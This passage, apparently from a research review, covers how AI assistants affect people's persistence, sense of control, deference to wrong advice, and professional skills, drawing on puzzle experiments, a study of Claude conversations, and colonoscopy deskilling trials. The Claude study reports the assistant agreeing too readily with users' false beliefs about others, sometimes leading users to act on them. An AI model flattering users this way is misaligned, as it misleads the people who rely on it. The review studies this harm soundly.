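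The stakes were equally low for both groups, so low stakes alone can't explain the difference. But they may have let a mild irritation change what people did. A student in an exam or an engineer repairing a failed system might feel the same irritation and carry on. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists when correct answers earn money.

Health Nerd also suspects that some controls were secretly using ChatGPT in another window throughout. This does happen in online studies. *Borrowed or kept?* flagged 21% of the group without AI for probable hidden use, judging by writing style, a method of unknown accuracy. Most controls in Experiment 2 can't have relied on a chatbot, or they would have solved far more than 77% of such simple problems, but a minority who did could account for part of the 6-point gap.

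### The debate about a "distaste for effort"

In *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?*, Dunham (October 2026) put that question to three people who study AI at work. Tom Davenport, a professor of management at Babson College, said yes, and that people who use AI to save time are "less interested in exercising their brains". Gabriella Kellerman of Boston Consulting Group had seen no evidence of an overall distaste for effort, only of over-reliance on AI for specific tasks. Steven Shaw of King's College London thought a distaste might follow later, but considered reinforcement the more likely mechanism, in which people who get good results from handing their reasoning over to AI do it again until it becomes a habit.

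The research behind these views does not address persistence after an assistant is taken away. Shaw co-wrote *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), a paper on "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI answers with little scrutiny. Someone could do this whenever an assistant is available and still work hard when it isn't. Kellerman studies "AI brain fry", the mental fatigue that comes from using or supervising AI tools beyond one's capacity. She takes it as a sign that people are making more effort than usual. Davenport's answer, as Dunham reports it, rests on general observation.

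In MIT Sloan's *AI can ease friction in life, but some effort can be good*, the researcher Hause Lin notes that people avoid unnecessary effort by default. An employee who hands a dull report to an assistant may therefore be acting on a preference that predates AI but is now easier to satisfy. To show that AI creates a distaste for effort, researchers would have to find that people avoid more effort after using it than they otherwise would, including when no assistant is available. The experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues come closest to such a test.

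There is some evidence for the habit Shaw describes. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who had requested a complete answer to one problem did so again on the next about 70% of the time without feedback on how they were using the assistant, and 56% of the time with it. Much of the repetition could come from stable differences between people, but the drop suggests that some of it was a habit that feedback could interrupt.

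### Replications and longer studies

That experiment is also the closest to an independent replication. In it, 137 people practised fractions with an assistant and 146 practised alone. On the unaided test, the first group solved 62% of the problems and the second 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results are compatible with scores from about 11 points lower to 5 points higher after AI help, so they do not contradict the 6-point gap in Experiment 2.

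The conditions were also gentler. Participants knew from the start that they would face an unaided test, and they saw the correct solution after every practice problem. The assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked. Fewer than 40% of the group ever asked for one. Maier and colleagues suggest that the small extra step of asking may have limited the harm. They didn't measure skipping, so the effect on persistence still has no independent replication.

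None of these experiments has followed persistence beyond a single session. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant and acknowledge that the effect might be gone hours later. *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning* tested students 14 days after they had lost their AI feedback and still found a benefit, but to their skill rather than their willingness to keep trying. A study of persistence could bring people back the next day for a longer set of unaided problems. If they have developed a habit of giving up, rather than just missing the assistant, they should still skip more problems than controls, and the difference should grow with each further session of AI help.

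## Feeling in control and handing decisions to an assistant

People who keep working hard with an assistant may still feel that they didn't produce the result. Years before ChatGPT, experiments with automated systems found that people's sense of agency weakened as the machine did more. People may also let an assistant decide for them without feeling less in control. The evidence on decisions comes mainly from puzzles with planted wrong answers and a large study of real conversations.

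### Measuring agency by misjudged time

Intentional binding is the apparent shortening of the time between a person's action and its effect. To measure it, an experimenter might ask someone to press a key that sounds a tone half a second later, then estimate the gap. The same person also estimates half-second gaps between events they did not cause. If their estimates average 430 milliseconds for their own key presses and 500 for the other events, the binding effect is 70 milliseconds. Researchers take a larger effect as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

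In another version, people watch a clock and report when they pressed the key and when they heard the tone. They place the key press later and the tone earlier than when each happens alone, so the two seem closer together. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes an early result that linked this illusion to intention. When researchers used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make people move involuntarily, the movement and the tone seemed further apart.

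### A flight simulator with four levels of automation

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used binding to study people supervising a simulated aircraft. The 13 participants worked at a French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Whenever another plane appeared on their route, the participant or the automation had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it.

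At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, entered it and pressed the button. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, the computer also entered the heading, so the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything while the participant watched. A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had avoided the other plane. It appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated the delay.

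Each step up in automation made the delay seem longer. Participants' ratings of how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre also fell at each step. At three of the four levels they pressed the same button and judged the same interval, so the feeling also depended on whether they had chosen and entered the heading themselves.

The two measures agreed closely, with an average within-person correlation of −0.84. But each correlation used only four points, one per level of automation, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly, even if they reflect different things. Participants also had less to do at the higher levels, and idle people may notice more of a delay. Automation had no significant effect on estimates of the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues attribute this to binding working over different time spans in different tasks.

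According to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, by Berberian and colleagues, some researchers suspect that a weaker sense of agency is one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails. The study did not test this, and it left open whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

### The feeling of control with AI assistants

*Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a review of research on AI writing tools, cites a study by Draxler and colleagues in which writers similarly felt less in control when they had more AI support. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, people also felt less in control while using ChatGPT, but their sense of control recovered once they worked alone.

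How people give an instruction may also matter. Didion and colleagues found that giving a specific instruction led people to judge that they had caused the outcome. The task was a simple game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. Players either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to let the computer choose at random.

When the computer chose the direction, players mostly judged that they had not caused the movement, even if it won them points. When they chose it themselves, that judgement changed, but there was no detectable difference in their time estimates. Someone who gives an assistant a detailed request might likewise, on reflection, take responsibility for the result without having the immediate feeling of having produced it.

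Binding may also be a poor guide to how in control people feel when they work with a machine. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, a study of people coordinating their movements with a partner, found that binding reflected the sense of agency when the partner was human but not when it was a computer. For AI assistants, people's own ratings of control are probably more informative for now, although they may give the answer they think is expected.

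### Binding may track causation instead

A more basic objection is that binding may come from seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not the cause is the person's own action. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, tested this in virtual reality by matching what people saw and felt, and the timing, in trials with and without an intentional action. Binding was equally strong in both.

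Psychologists still disagree about how much intention adds. In a replication study, *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) challenged the virtual-reality result. Another 2024 paper states its conclusion in its title, *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*.

*The developmental profile of temporal binding*, a study of children and adults, supports an intermediate position, that causation alone produces some binding and acting oneself adds to it. Participants judged the delay between two events as shorter when the experimenter caused the second event than when the events were unrelated, and as shorter still when they caused it themselves.

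If the objection is right, participants' time estimates in the flight simulator show that they saw a weaker causal link between the command and its result, but nothing more about agency. Their ratings don't settle whether the objection is right, because the rating question was also about causation. Either way, participants correctly thought that they contributed less when the computer did more.

It would be more worrying if people lost control and did not feel it. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) discusses forcing, a stage magic technique in which a magician steers a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels that they chose freely. Experiments have confirmed that people can be steered in this way and still feel free. Toida therefore separates two questions, "Did my action cause this?" and "Did this choice come from me?", and binding bears only on the first.

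An assistant could influence a choice in the same way. Suppose a manager asks it to pick the three best of 80 job applicants, then interviews them and hires one. The manager made the final choice and may feel fully in control. But if the assistant left out the applicant the manager would have preferred, neither a rating of control nor a time estimate will reveal it. To detect this influence, researchers have to vary the assistant's recommendations and see whether people's decisions change.

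### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments. They distinguish cognitive surrender, which is adopting AI answers with little scrutiny, from cognitive offloading, which they define as delegating some of the work while still using one's own judgement. Most researchers use "cognitive offloading" more broadly.

Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

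In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same page. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants could ignore the assistant or question it as much as they liked.

People with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong advice. The last two figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

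The 79.8% figure is too high as a measure of how often the assistant misled people, because many who followed its bad advice would have made the same mistake anyway. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong.

The drop in accuracy gives a better idea of the harm. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles for which the assistant was set to be wrong, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If the assistant made no difference to the rest, wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528) on the puzzles where people asked for it. That is still a large effect, since most of these people could have found the error with a little arithmetic.

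People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

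The same data also show why following the assistant could be sensible. If it is right with probability p, and people rely on it as they did in the first experiment, the percentage of puzzles they solve is

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

When p is above about 0.36, this exceeds the 45.8% that people scored alone. Even an assistant that was wrong half the time raised the average score to about 51%. Ordinary assistants rarely fail puzzles this short, so participants may also have had good reason to trust this one until they saw evidence of its mistakes.

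### What made people reject wrong advice

The third experiment gave some participants that evidence and a reason to use it. All 450 people could use the assistant on every puzzle but one. About half also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it, and received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
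| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved, assistant set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved, assistant set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved, no assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People given rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But when they asked for an answer and it was wrong, they still accepted it more than half the time.

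The last three rows are less encouraging. Rewards and feedback raised scores on all the puzzles, including the one without an assistant, so much of the improvement probably came from trying harder. The gap in scores between puzzles on which the assistant was right and those on which it was wrong hardly changed, from 38 percentage points to 36, so people's success still depended heavily on the assistant's accuracy.

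Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. This matters outside the laboratory because an employer can reward accuracy, but few people find out within seconds whether an assistant's advice about a contract or a medical symptom was right.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered scores but did not clearly make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. But with the limit, people who resisted the wrong advice reached the correct answer less often before time ran out.

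In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. For people who scored one standard deviation above average on a two-minute reasoning test, the odds were more than three-quarters lower. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would improve their judgement. Lower trust might also lead them to reject good advice.

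Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave classified as cognitive surrender 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer. They inferred this from people's answers alone, so someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the assistant agree would count as having surrendered. An experiment could separate such people from those who just copied by recording each person's own answer before showing them the assistant's.

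### What users hand over in real conversations

Puzzles have correct answers and low stakes, whereas many decisions people bring to an assistant have neither. Sharma and colleagues studied such decisions in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic. They looked for three kinds of what they call disempowerment potential:

- **Reality distortion potential:** The conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them.
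- **Value judgement distortion potential:** The user lets the assistant make moral judgements for them. They might ask whether their partner is a bad person and accept its verdict.
- **Action distortion potential:** The user hands over actions that ought to reflect their own values. They might send a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

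Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common was severe reality distortion potential, at 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

Conversations about personal matters carried more risk. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health and wellness or society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of all use, it was below 1%. These percentages include moderate cases, so they are not comparable with the 0.076%.

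Users often invited the assistant's influence. In conversations with reality distortion potential, the assistant more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed than invented false claims, and the user then built on its agreement. These conversations were most often about what someone else thought or felt, which an assistant can't know from the user's account alone. Users who handed over moral judgements or actions typically asked outright for a verdict or a script, and seldom objected to what they got.

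All these rates are approximate. In a check against human raters, more than 95% of the model's scores were within one level of the human score, but the scale has only four levels, so a score one level off could mean rating a moderate case as severe. Small errors matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. Another measure in the study, meant to find users who treat the AI as their master, also picked up users who made the AI call *them* "Master".

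### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues explain "potential" with the example of a doctor. Doctors control access to medicines and shape how patients understand their own health, so they could easily override what a patient wants, but they may not use their position that way. Likewise, a high rating for a conversation with Claude means the user could have been misled or overruled, not that they were.

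The paper calls disempowerment "actualized" when someone adopts a false belief, or judges or acts against their own values. The researchers looked for signs of this within the conversations. They found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs the assistant had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages it had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

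Sharma and colleagues found no actualized distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. A user who comes to regret a decision may never tell the assistant, and one who has adopted the assistant's values may have no regrets. They therefore regard their rates as probable lower bounds. That is reasonable for harm that leaves no trace in a conversation, although the cases they did find could still include false positives.

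The study also can't show how these users would have fared without Claude. A person who believes their colleagues are spying on them might have found agreement in an online forum, and a friend might have urged a user to send the same angry message. To estimate the assistant's own effect, researchers would need a comparison group without it, or with a version that agrees less readily.

### A rise without a clear cause

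Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The steepest part of the rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate climbed over several months rather than jumping when the models came out, so the releases alone can't explain it. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

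Users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or more of the people who leave ratings may be vulnerable. Some of the increase could also come from better models. If models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people send a thumbs-down about broken code, and conversations about personal troubles make up a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common. People who leave ratings are also unlikely to be typical users, so the trend may not hold for Claude's users as a whole.

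### When deferring is an exercise of agency

A patient who follows a good doctor's advice keeps their effective agency, the actual ability to form judgements, act on them and change outcomes. They want to recover, have reason to think the doctor knows how, and are more likely to succeed than if they treated themselves. Sharma and colleagues therefore count deference as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, since a system may be statistically better than its user.

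How often people follow an assistant is therefore a poor measure of lost agency. A better measure is whether they would stop following it if it proved unreliable. People in the third puzzle experiment partly passed this test, because those given rewards and feedback rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more good advice. A further experiment could give people assistants that are right 50%, 80% or 99% of the time and measure how closely their trust follows the assistant's accuracy.

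Personal decisions are harder to correct in this way. Someone who leaves their partner on an assistant's advice never sees how the relationship would have gone. Whether the choice was right also depends partly on what they care about, which the assistant can learn only from them. Sharma and colleagues cite randomised research by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that the advice does not improve their well-being.

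A person can stand by a decision that made them less happy, so well-being is not the same as agency. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. Such a study could ask people months after a decision whether they still regard it as their own, and compare them with people who took a similar problem to a friend.

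## Loss of skills people already have

In the experiments on persistence, people worked alone minutes after losing an assistant, but deskilling can take months or years to appear. Psychologists studied it long before today's AI by testing people who had stopped using what they had learned.

In 1998, Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 such studies. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* that losses grew from almost nothing straight after training to a d of about −1.4 after a year without practice. After that year, someone who had been average at the end of training would score below about 92% of people who had just finished it. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded faster than physical skills that depend on speed.

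The figure for a full year probably rests on little data. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis of skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews covered a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps. The newer analysis uses 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports.

Working with an assistant also differs from no longer using a skill at all. A translator who lets an AI write the first draft still reads two languages all day, and she may have decades of practice rather than a training course. The 1998 figures are a better guide to tasks that people hand over completely.

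### Pilots, drivers and accountants

Airline pilots were among the first professionals to keep a job while automation did much of it for them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand using only raw instrument readings. The researchers counted significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

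*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. That fits the meta-analysis, in which cognitive skills faded faster. But without earlier scores for the same pilots, it is hard to tell which skills had faded and which had never been strong. Manual skills may also fade, since Krakauer cites evidence that in pilots they depend on recent practice.

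Satellite navigation takes over a mental task that most people once did themselves. Krakauer contrasts it with paper maps, which leave people with knowledge of an area that they keep without the map. People who rely on satellite navigation tend to form poorer spatial memories, and Krakauer cites a study that followed users over time and found that their spatial memory declined. He attributes the difference to the fact that a map shows how places relate to one another, while a navigation device works out the route out of sight and gives instructions.

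Some of the apparent loss of skill from navigation devices may only be a failure to learn particular places. A driver who follows spoken directions through a new town may never learn its layout, but could still find her way through the next town with a map. People who use the devices more may also navigate worse because those with a poor sense of direction rely on them more, although following the same people over time helps to show which came first.

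The accountants whom Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described in 2018 come closest to complete disuse of their skills. They had relied on an automated accounting system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026). A study of one group can't show how common such losses are, but the result is what the research on disuse would predict for procedures that people do from memory and don't practise for ten years.

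### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Colonoscopy is a harder test of whether AI erodes skills, because the doctors kept practising. A doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large intestine with a flexible camera and removes growths called polyps, some of which are adenomas that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. AI detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen in real time.

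*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and from then on the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

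The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. Before AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

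AI was randomly assigned to days rather than to endoscopists. All 19 endoscopists began using it at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group that continued without it. Anything else that changed at these centres in the winter of 2021–22 could have contributed to the drop.

If AI caused the drop, it probably did so by changing how closely the endoscopists looked, not by depriving them of practice. In the later period, they did 82% as many unaided procedures as before, and on AI days they still steered the camera and watched the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when it is off.

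Two experiments have been cited as evidence that AI can lead people to look less carefully. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. In the other, doctors who read mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But these participants had AI or expected to have it, whereas the Polish endoscopists could see that theirs was off. The experiments therefore show how a habit of looking less carefully might begin, but not that it carries over to unaided work.

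### Did the endoscopists change, or the patients?

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, some done with AI and some without. The later patients may therefore have differed from the earlier ones.

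Among patients examined without AI, those examined later were slightly younger (a median of 59 versus 62) and more often men (45% versus 38%), differences that should respectively lower and raise the number of adenomas. The statistical adjustment accounted for sex, but for age only by whether a patient was over or under 60. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

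Zhou (2025), an endoscopist at Stanford, writes in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that differences between the patients probably remain despite the adjustment. Zhou also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, meaning how long an endoscopist spends inspecting the intestine while pulling the camera back. A shorter inspection could find fewer adenomas, whatever the endoscopist's skill.

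The results from the days when AI was used give a further reason for doubt. With the software on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found before AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02). AI usually raises detection. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which the odds of finding an adenoma rose by 22% where the devices were available. The interval in the Polish study rules out a gain that large over the period before AI.

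If the Polish endoscopists had looked less carefully only when the AI was off, the gap in detection between AI days and other days should have been larger than the software's usual benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which this software raised detection by about 20%, but in Poland detection was only 13% higher on AI days than on other days. Because the study was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 7% lower to 37% higher, so the endoscopists may still have looked less carefully on days without AI. But a change in the patients would more simply explain why detection was low on both kinds of day.

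Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently, suggesting that AI looked helpful in many randomised trials partly because endoscopists had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the endoscopists in each trial's AI-free group had used AI before. In the American study, the AI-free group worked at other hospitals, which AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes as sites that did not use the technology. Detection rose by about 4 percentage points at the hospitals with AI and fell by 0.7 points at the others. Deskilling in the comparison group is therefore unlikely to explain that gain.

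The Polish drop was also uneven. Detection rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres that started at 29.4% and 39.7%, and by less at the two that started near 22%. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen men's from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it explains the overall drop less well, because the researchers did not choose the centres for having high rates.

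The endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate before AI (0.062 per procedure) and after (0.063). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Any growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones, but the confidence interval for advanced adenomas is consistent with a fall or rise of about half.

### The Norwegian trial

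*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. The trial covered 5,013 procedures between November 2021 and June 2025. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

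The main measure was the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The odds ratios compare the last phase with the first.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

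AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before.

Most of the inexperienced group's apparent lasting improvement, to 36.3%, comes from a change in who did the procedures. Three of the seven endoscopists, who had all found fewer polyps than average from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. A model that allows for differences between endoscopists gives an odds ratio of 1.03, which is almost no change.

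A loss could still have gone undetected. Applied to the rates before AI, the interval for experienced endoscopists runs from a loss of about 5 points (from 28.3% to about 23%) to a gain of about 2 points. The interval for inexperienced endoscopists runs from a loss of about 5 points (from 31.9% to about 27%) to a gain of about 7 points.

The experienced group's interval excludes the Polish odds ratio of 0.69, which would have lowered their rate to about 21%. But the Polish figure is uncertain too, and a direct comparison of the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the two studies' estimates differ in direction but don't clearly contradict each other.

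The comparison between the first and last phases also doesn't account for differences between patients. The inexperienced endoscopists' patients were older in the last phase (a median of 61 versus 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15% versus 26%). Endoscopists in this trial found more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with the disease, so the later patients probably had more polyps to find. The inexperienced endoscopists had also gained more than a year of experience on average between the two phases. Both changes could have hidden some loss of skill.

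### Reconciling the studies

The Polish study counted any adenoma, however small, while the Norwegian study counted only polyps that the endoscopist judged to be at least 5 millimetres across, whether or not they were adenomas. An endoscopist who began to overlook tiny adenomas but still found every larger polyp would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The steady number of advanced adenomas found in Poland is consistent with that pattern.

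Both studies excluded patients from the main screening programmes, and the median age was about 60 in each, but only the Norwegian trial included people with inflammatory bowel disease. Because Pedersen and colleagues compared endoscopists with themselves, a difference between the two countries' patients would matter only if it changed how much skill the endoscopists could lose.

Heavier use of AI does not explain the Polish drop. The experienced Norwegians averaged about 180 procedures with AI, compared with about 39 for the Polish endoscopists in their study's data, which leave out the familiarisation period and any screening work. If each assisted procedure reduced skill, the Norwegians should have lost more.

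Pedersen and colleagues also emphasise that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. AI might make people less attentive only while they use it regularly, and they might recover fully soon after they stop. The last Norwegian phase lasted months, so a dip in the first few weeks might not show up in the average.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) tests this explanation, because AI remained in use throughout the study. It followed one Japanese hospital for three years with AI in half its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 procedures with AI to 2,356 without, matched on patients' characteristics. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates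 kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Procedures analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| What counted | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| AI in use at the same time? | Yes, on other days | No | Yes, in other rooms |
| Detection without AI | Fell by 6 points | No significant change | Did not decline |

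The lack of a decline at the Japanese hospital suggests that occasional access to AI is not enough to make endoscopists careless without it. But this study was not randomised either, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary experience could have masked a loss. A three-year trend could also hide a short dip in the first months, like the one in Poland.

Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely for endoscopists who still sometimes work without AI, but a smaller or temporary loss is possible. Randomly assigning endoscopists, rather than patients, would resolve most of the doubts, because both groups would then work through the same months and the same changes in patients. The American study comes close to this, since it chose at random which hospitals received the devices. Switching the devices off for a sample of procedures would show whether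 endoscopists at those hospitals now find fewer adenomas without AI than endoscopists at the other hospitals.

### The evidence from other professions

The most direct evidence on whether current AI erodes established skills comes from endoscopy, and even that is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical literature up to August 2026 on AI and doctors' diagnostic work. It relies mainly on nine studies, and only the Polish one tested unaided skill after a period with AI. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Sánchez alone chose the studies, by judgement, and the nine don't include the Norwegian or Japanese work, which would have made the results more favourable to AI.

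Lenharo reports that deskilling seems to be starting in computer science as well as medicine. The computer science example is an experiment in which software engineers learned less from a new task when they had an AI assistant. This is evidence of never-skilling, but it doesn't show that experienced engineers are forgetting what they knew.

Endoscopists may also be a poor guide to other professions. Detection software marks areas on a screen and leaves the rest of the procedure to the doctor. A language model can write a whole contract or program, so a lawyer or programmer who uses one may stop doing the underlying work, which would make their situation more like the accountants' than the endoscopists'. But many of them will still read and correct what the assistant produces, and nobody has established how much of a skill that preserves.

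A loss of skill among programmers or lawyers would also be harder to detect. Hospitals can calculate a standard measure of endoscopists' performance from their normal work, but there is no comparable measure for people who use general-purpose assistants. Fan describes this measurement gap.

### Noticing one's own decline

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the Polish researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the results surprised him. He works at one of the four centres, so the drop evidently wasn't obvious to everyone working there.

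An endoscopist might not notice their own detection rate falling. After AI arrived, the 19 Polish endoscopists averaged 34 unaided procedures each over the three months. Each would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old detection rate and about eight at the new one. Chance alone would typically move the count by two or three in either direction. Endoscopists also get no sign at the time that they have missed an adenoma.

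Improvements are hard to notice too. In the American study, AI raised detection by about 4 points, or one extra patient in every 24. Yet Calafiore reports that 40% of surveyed endoscopists who had the devices said they had no effect on their own detection rate. Some of them may have been right, since an average gain doesn't mean everyone improved. But the survey suggests that people's impressions are a poor way to detect a change of this size.

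An assistant could make a decline even harder to notice, because the assisted work stays good. Calafiore quotes a warning, from an editorial on the American study, that AI might be a crutch that hides trainees' lack of skill until someone takes it away. The same could happen to an experienced professional who rarely works without AI. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, for example, stayed about as confident when their assistant gave them more wrong answers.

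Macnamara and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI assistance might make people's skills decay faster without their noticing. To answer this directly, a study would have to ask people to estimate their unaided performance and then test it, both before and after a period of using AI. None of the colonoscopy studies did this.

Many professionals worry about losing their skills. In a 2026 survey of American health-care workers that Lenharo describes, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they might lose skills by relying too much on AI. People with this worry know about the risk in general, but they may still not know which skills they are losing, or whether they are losing any.

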